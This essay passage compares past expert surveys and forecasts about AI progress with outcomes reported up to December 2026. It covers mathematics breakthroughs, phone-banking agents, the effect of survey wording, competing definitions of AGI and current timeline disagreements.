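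In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers many of the same questions and added some new tasks, such as solving a famous open problem in mathematics (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). The table shows when each group thought the odds would reach 50%.

| Task | 2016 survey | 2023 survey | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone banking as good as human operators' | 2024 | by 2033 | nobody has shown it |
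| Good answers to questions with no definite answer | 2026 | by 2033 | done |
| Publishable theorems | about 2060 | 2045 | mostly done |
| A famous unsolved mathematical problem | not asked | 2050 | done |
| High-level machine intelligence | 2061 | 2047 | not yet |

### Theorems before telephone calls

The phone banking task includes one-off requests, such as helping to order a replacement card or explaining part of the bank's website, and the machine must not annoy customers more than people do. Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so the forecast could be right even though banks still employ people to answer such calls. Tests of voice systems are better evidence. GPT-Realtime-2.1 completed only a fifth of its simulated banking calls, although those calls were harder than most real ones. A determined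 laboratory might do much better, but the forecast of 2024 was probably too early.

*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a blog post from early 2023, judged that AI could already respond well to questions with no definite answer, such as how safe it is to see a chiropractor, more than three years earlier than the survey's forecast.

AI progressed in mathematics much faster than either group expected. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the million-dollar Millennium Prize problems, in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected AI to solve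 a problem of this kind in about 2050.

The 2023 task allowed no human help beyond the list of problems. Credit for Navier–Stokes is also disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but OpenAI denies having seen that work. Even if he is right, the forecast was still off by decades.

It is less clear whether AI has done the task about publishable theorems, because that task requires thinking of the theorems as well as proving them, and people posed both of these famous problems long ago. But AI now proves new results in large numbers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (October 2026), in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*, report that OpenAI released hundreds of them in October. About 70% of the graduate students and postdocs they surveyed thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen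 over the previous couple of months.

Many AI researchers seem to have judged a task's difficulty by how few people can do it. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 which occupation would be among the last that machines could take over, the most common answers were computer and mathematical occupations, which include work few people can do, such as proving new theorems. Almost anyone can learn to help a customer order a bank card over the phone, but the call uses abilities people hardly notice in themselves, such as following speech on a bad line and sensing when someone has finished talking. The roboticist Hans Moravec remarked in the 1980s that such things are often harder for machines than tasks people consider intellectually demanding.

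Mathematics also has the advantage that a computer can check a proof, so one success among thousands of failures is enough. If an agent had a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a proof, the chance of at least one success in 10,000 independent attempts would be

1 − 0.999^10,000 > 99.99%.

A bank needs nearly every call to be handled correctly. If a machine got each call right 99.9% of the time, its chance of getting 1,000 in a row right would be only 0.999^1,000, or about 37%. The first calculation assumes independent attempts, which may not be true of OpenAI's agents, but it shows how a system far too unreliable for a bank could still make discoveries in mathematics. The agents also had 88 hours, while a caller expects an answer within seconds.

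AI's results in games also don't match human ideas of difficulty. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Anthropic's Claude first finished Pokémon Red, a video game that many children have completed, in May 2026, after about 112,000 steps.

### How the wording changes the forecast

Dates such as 2024 and 2061 look more precise than they are. Each respondent gave three combinations of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, with Fᵢ(t) as the probability that person i gave to the task being feasible within t years, and then averaged the curves:

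F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N.

The wait of 8.2 years is the point where this average reaches 50%. Only 31 people answered the question about phone banking.

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take for machines to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being able to do a task. They asked the others how likely this was within 10, 20 and 50 years. The two questions should give the same forecast, but AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) shows that they didn't. For phone banking, the median answers to the question about years were six years for a 50% chance and ten for a 90% chance, while the median answer to the question about probabilities was only a 40% chance within ten years. The lack of a machine as good as bank staff by mid-2026 was therefore either very unlikely or slightly more likely than not, depending on the question.

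Forecasts for other tasks also depended on how the question was worded. Grace (2017) reports that the median respondent thought either 28 or 16 of the survey's 32 tasks were more likely than not to be feasible for AI within ten years, depending on the wording. In 2023, the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence was 17 years with one wording and 34 with the other.

An even larger gap appeared when Grace and colleagues asked about occupations instead of tasks. The 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. If a machine can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it should be able to do every job made up of those tasks. Grace and colleagues don't know the reason for the gap, but before asking about all occupations they asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have reminded people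 of obstacles. Because the forecast moves by 69 years when the question changes, it is weak evidence about when general AI will arrive.

The forecasts for particular tasks were better than this suggests, at least at first. The blog post from early 2023 found that AI had managed ten of the 32 tasks, when the researchers' answers implied about nine. It also calculated a Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts:

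Brier score = average of (p − o)²,

where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if they had expected everything to take half as long again (0.26), or if someone had shuffled their dates among the tasks at random (0.31).

These differences are small, and the judgements about what AI had achieved were partly subjective. One commenter pointed out that respondents to a 2022 survey expected some things to take about five years that ChatGPT did a few months later, so the 2016 group may have been lucky.

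By the same score, the researchers did badly on the two tasks that matter most here. When asked about years, they gave AI a 90% chance of managing phone banking by mid-2026 and a 10% chance of managing the theorems. If AI has in fact managed the theorems but not phone banking, the squared error is 0.81 for each, more than three times the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. It would be unfair to judge a survey on two tasks picked afterwards, but these are among the first that someone comparing conversation with general intelligence would have checked.

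### A story about 2026 and its critics

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a story describing how he expected each year up to 2026 to unfold. In the story, AI assistants finally become part of ordinary life in 2026. Kokotajlo was pleased with that prediction when he went through the story with Collier (2026) for *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. His estimate that hundreds of millions of people would regularly talk to chatbots by 2026 was too low, since ChatGPT alone has more than a billion users.

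He also wrongly expected AI propaganda to divide the internet into separate political camps, and he expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did. He thought developers would make assistants capable of long tasks by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray one another. Developers mostly used mathematics, programming and web research instead.

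*Evaluating What 2026 Looks Like So Far* (2025) graded 35 predictions from the story's first three years and judged 19 completely right. The share judged completely right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024. The evaluator spent only about an hour grading and relied mostly on intuition. Selection bias is also a problem, since people reread this story because much of it came true and have forgotten many other forecasts from 2021.

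In December 2022, a sceptic went through the story year by year in the comments on the forum post *Updating my AI timelines*. The sceptic still couldn't get a language model to order a USB stick online. Kokotajlo thought this would work by 2024, but the sceptic doubted that such tools would do any task effectively by themselves. The sceptic also predicted that applications would stay in a "twilight of almost working", promising enough for articles about the future but not in real use. That prediction proved wrong within 14 months, when Klarna's assistant handled two-thirds of the company's customer service chats.

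The sceptic's reasons have held up better than the prediction. The sceptic argued that spam filters can work unsupervised because a wrong decision about one email hardly matters, but that a factory could not let AI order its materials because a single stupid mistake might stop production. Many companies and researchers still restrict or supervise AI where mistakes could be serious. SEB lets its robot block cards but not unblock them, and a doctor watched every conversation in the first trial of Google's AMIE with real patients. The sceptic also thought that propaganda would change society much more slowly than in the story, and Kokotajlo came to agree.

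Soon after ChatGPT's release, another forum participant predicted that chatbots would become little more useful until they were already AGI and could teach themselves advanced mathematics. The participant thought that polishing a chatbot for real work would take a long time and would itself be enough to produce AGI. If this had been right, useful assistants would have arrived at the same time as AGI.

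Adapting the models was much quicker than that. Penda Health's clinicians in Nairobi made fewer mistakes with a tool based on GPT-4o, a model that could not be relied on to discover new mathematics. AI that could do so came later. In Kokotajlo's story, useful assistants also arrived first, but general AI followed soon after. He stopped the story at 2026 partly because, in his draft for 2027, AI became general and powerful enough to count as AGI by the definition he preferred. Someone can therefore be right that useful assistants will come first and still expect AGI only a year later.

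### One technology, many services

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed thinking of general AI as a growing collection of AI services, such as translation, programming and design, each with a limited task. Many people had instead imagined a single machine that could do everything and pursued its own goals. In Drexler's collection, some services would help develop new ones, and others would coordinate them. If the collection could supply a service for almost any task, and create one where it was missing, it would have general intelligence as a whole, even though no single service did.

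In this model, the services cover more and more of what people do until hardly anything is left, without a machine necessarily reaching human level all at once. Useful assistants would then be among the first parts of general AI, so it would make little sense to ask whether they came before it.

Drexler reviewed the model in 2023 and thought it still described the use of AI well, but he granted that the technology had surprised him. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services. Instead, one general technology, the language model, could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write programs. Developers adapted it to each role with instructions and extra training. This was easier because language models were already general. Drexler also acknowledged that they weakened his argument that a single general agent would be needlessly complicated to build.

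Assistant services are often narrow, but most of them run on general-purpose models. Specialisation has sometimes added surprisingly little. In the trial by Kuta and colleagues, a therapy app helped with depression hardly more than ordinary ChatGPT did.

People who argued in advance that AI could hold useful conversations without reaching human level often imagined narrow systems, such as Bar-Hillel's translation machine with its chemistry glossary. Some narrow systems were built, including the scripted chatbot Woebot. But the assistants that spread to a billion people came from a technology with broad knowledge of the world.

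### Has human-level AI already arrived?

Early 2024 is a reasonable date for the arrival of useful assistants, because Klarna's assistant was then doing a large amount of ordinary work. Simpler chatbots had already been useful for years. The date for human-level AI depends on the definition.

In *Levels of AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) separate how well a system performs from how many kinds of task it can do. A general system is "emerging" if it equals or somewhat outperforms an unskilled person at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It is "competent" if it at least matches the median skilled adult, and the higher levels require it to beat 90%, 99% and all skilled adults. They classed ChatGPT as emerging AGI and thought no system had yet reached the competent level. By the "emerging" standard, general AI arrived with the first popular assistant,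 or even slightly before assistants were much use to companies.

The levels show how much people can disagree about the same machine. But "competent" is hard to apply when a model's abilities are very uneven. A model that outperforms nearly every mathematician but loses track of a customer's request can't be assigned a single level unless someone decides how many weaknesses a general system may have.

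*A Definition of AGI*, by Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), deals with unevenness by adding up separate abilities. It sets the standard at a well-educated adult and gives equal weight to ten areas, including mathematics, reasoning, speed and several kinds of memory. If sᵢ is the share of area i that a model has mastered, then

AGI score = 10% × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀).

By this definition of human-level AI, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories, so full marks everywhere else would have given it 90%. Companies were using assistants for real work when AI was less than a third of the way to human level by this measure.

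The equal weights are a choice, and different weights could change the result a lot. A single score can't represent both a call about a lost card, where memory matters little, and an office job, where memory may matter more than all the mathematics. Dwarkesh Patel argued this when he complained that he couldn't teach a model as he would an employee.

Chen and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2026, conclude that AI has already reached human-level general intelligence. They argue that critics demand too much, because we call people intelligent even though they make mistakes and aren't good at everything. This is a fair objection to definitions that no human could meet. But allowing for mistakes and gaps in ability makes the claim less informative for an employer, who wants to know whether AI can do a particular job. A generally intelligent person who can't run a call centre can usually learn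 to, but it is much less certain that a current model can.

High-level machine intelligence requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. It has not arrived, because there are still many tasks, including physical ones, that machines can't do that way. The researchers surveyed in 2023 expected it to take 17 years before a machine could install the electrical wiring in a new house.

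| Definition | Has it arrived by December 2026? | Lead of useful assistants, from early 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues' "emerging" level | yes, with ChatGPT | none |
| General intelligence, as Chen and colleagues judge it | yes, by early 2026 | at most two years |
| Hendrycks and colleagues' score of 100% | not by late 2025 | more than a year and a half |
| High-level machine intelligence | no | nearly three years so far |

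Only the "emerging" level, the least demanding of these definitions, removes the lead entirely. Denying that useful assistants came first therefore requires counting a system as human-level when it only matched unskilled people at many tasks. On the stricter definitions the assistants did come first, but their lead so far is a few years, much less than the 35 that the 2016 survey implied.

### How long could the lead become?

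How much longer general AI will take is very uncertain, partly because AI's abilities are growing quickly in some kinds of work and slowly in others. Kinniment and colleagues at METR measure progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Most of the tasks involve software. In March 2025 the horizon was about an hour. In November 2026 METR reported that it was doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with answers that a computer can check.

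If the doubling continued, the horizon after m more months would be

27 hours × 2^(m/3.6).

It would pass 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, in September 2027 if the trend held, but the trend could slow down or speed up. The figure is also a poor guide to conversation. A service call takes minutes, yet the best voice system in the tests by Bhosale and colleagues completed only about half of its simulated calls and errands, even though AI can evidently manage 27 hours of programming.

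Forecasters in 2026 disagree by more than 20 years. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) asked when AI would beat 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert said 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2047.

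The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, expects general AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), its forecasters give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They rely mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Their record gives some reason for caution, since the group found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in its own scenario.

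The AI Futures Project's standard is, if anything, harder to meet, so the definitions don't explain this disagreement. The timing of the polls explains part of it, because the Forecasting Research Institute collected its answers in April and May, before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Wording may also matter. The institute asked about occupations and the AI Futures Project about tasks, and in all three surveys by Grace and her colleagues, researchers gave much later dates for occupations than for tasks. I don't expect that to account for the whole gap, since the two groups also disagree about whether AI can speed up its own development.

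If the institute's panel is right, useful assistants will have arrived more than 20 years before general AI, which is enough time for a generation of workers to change occupation. If the AI Futures Project is right, the gap could be about four years, which is less time than Narayanan thinks most organisations need to rearrange their work. In that case, a bank that waits for a machine as good as its staff on every kind of call may not get one until the same machine can also do their managers' work.
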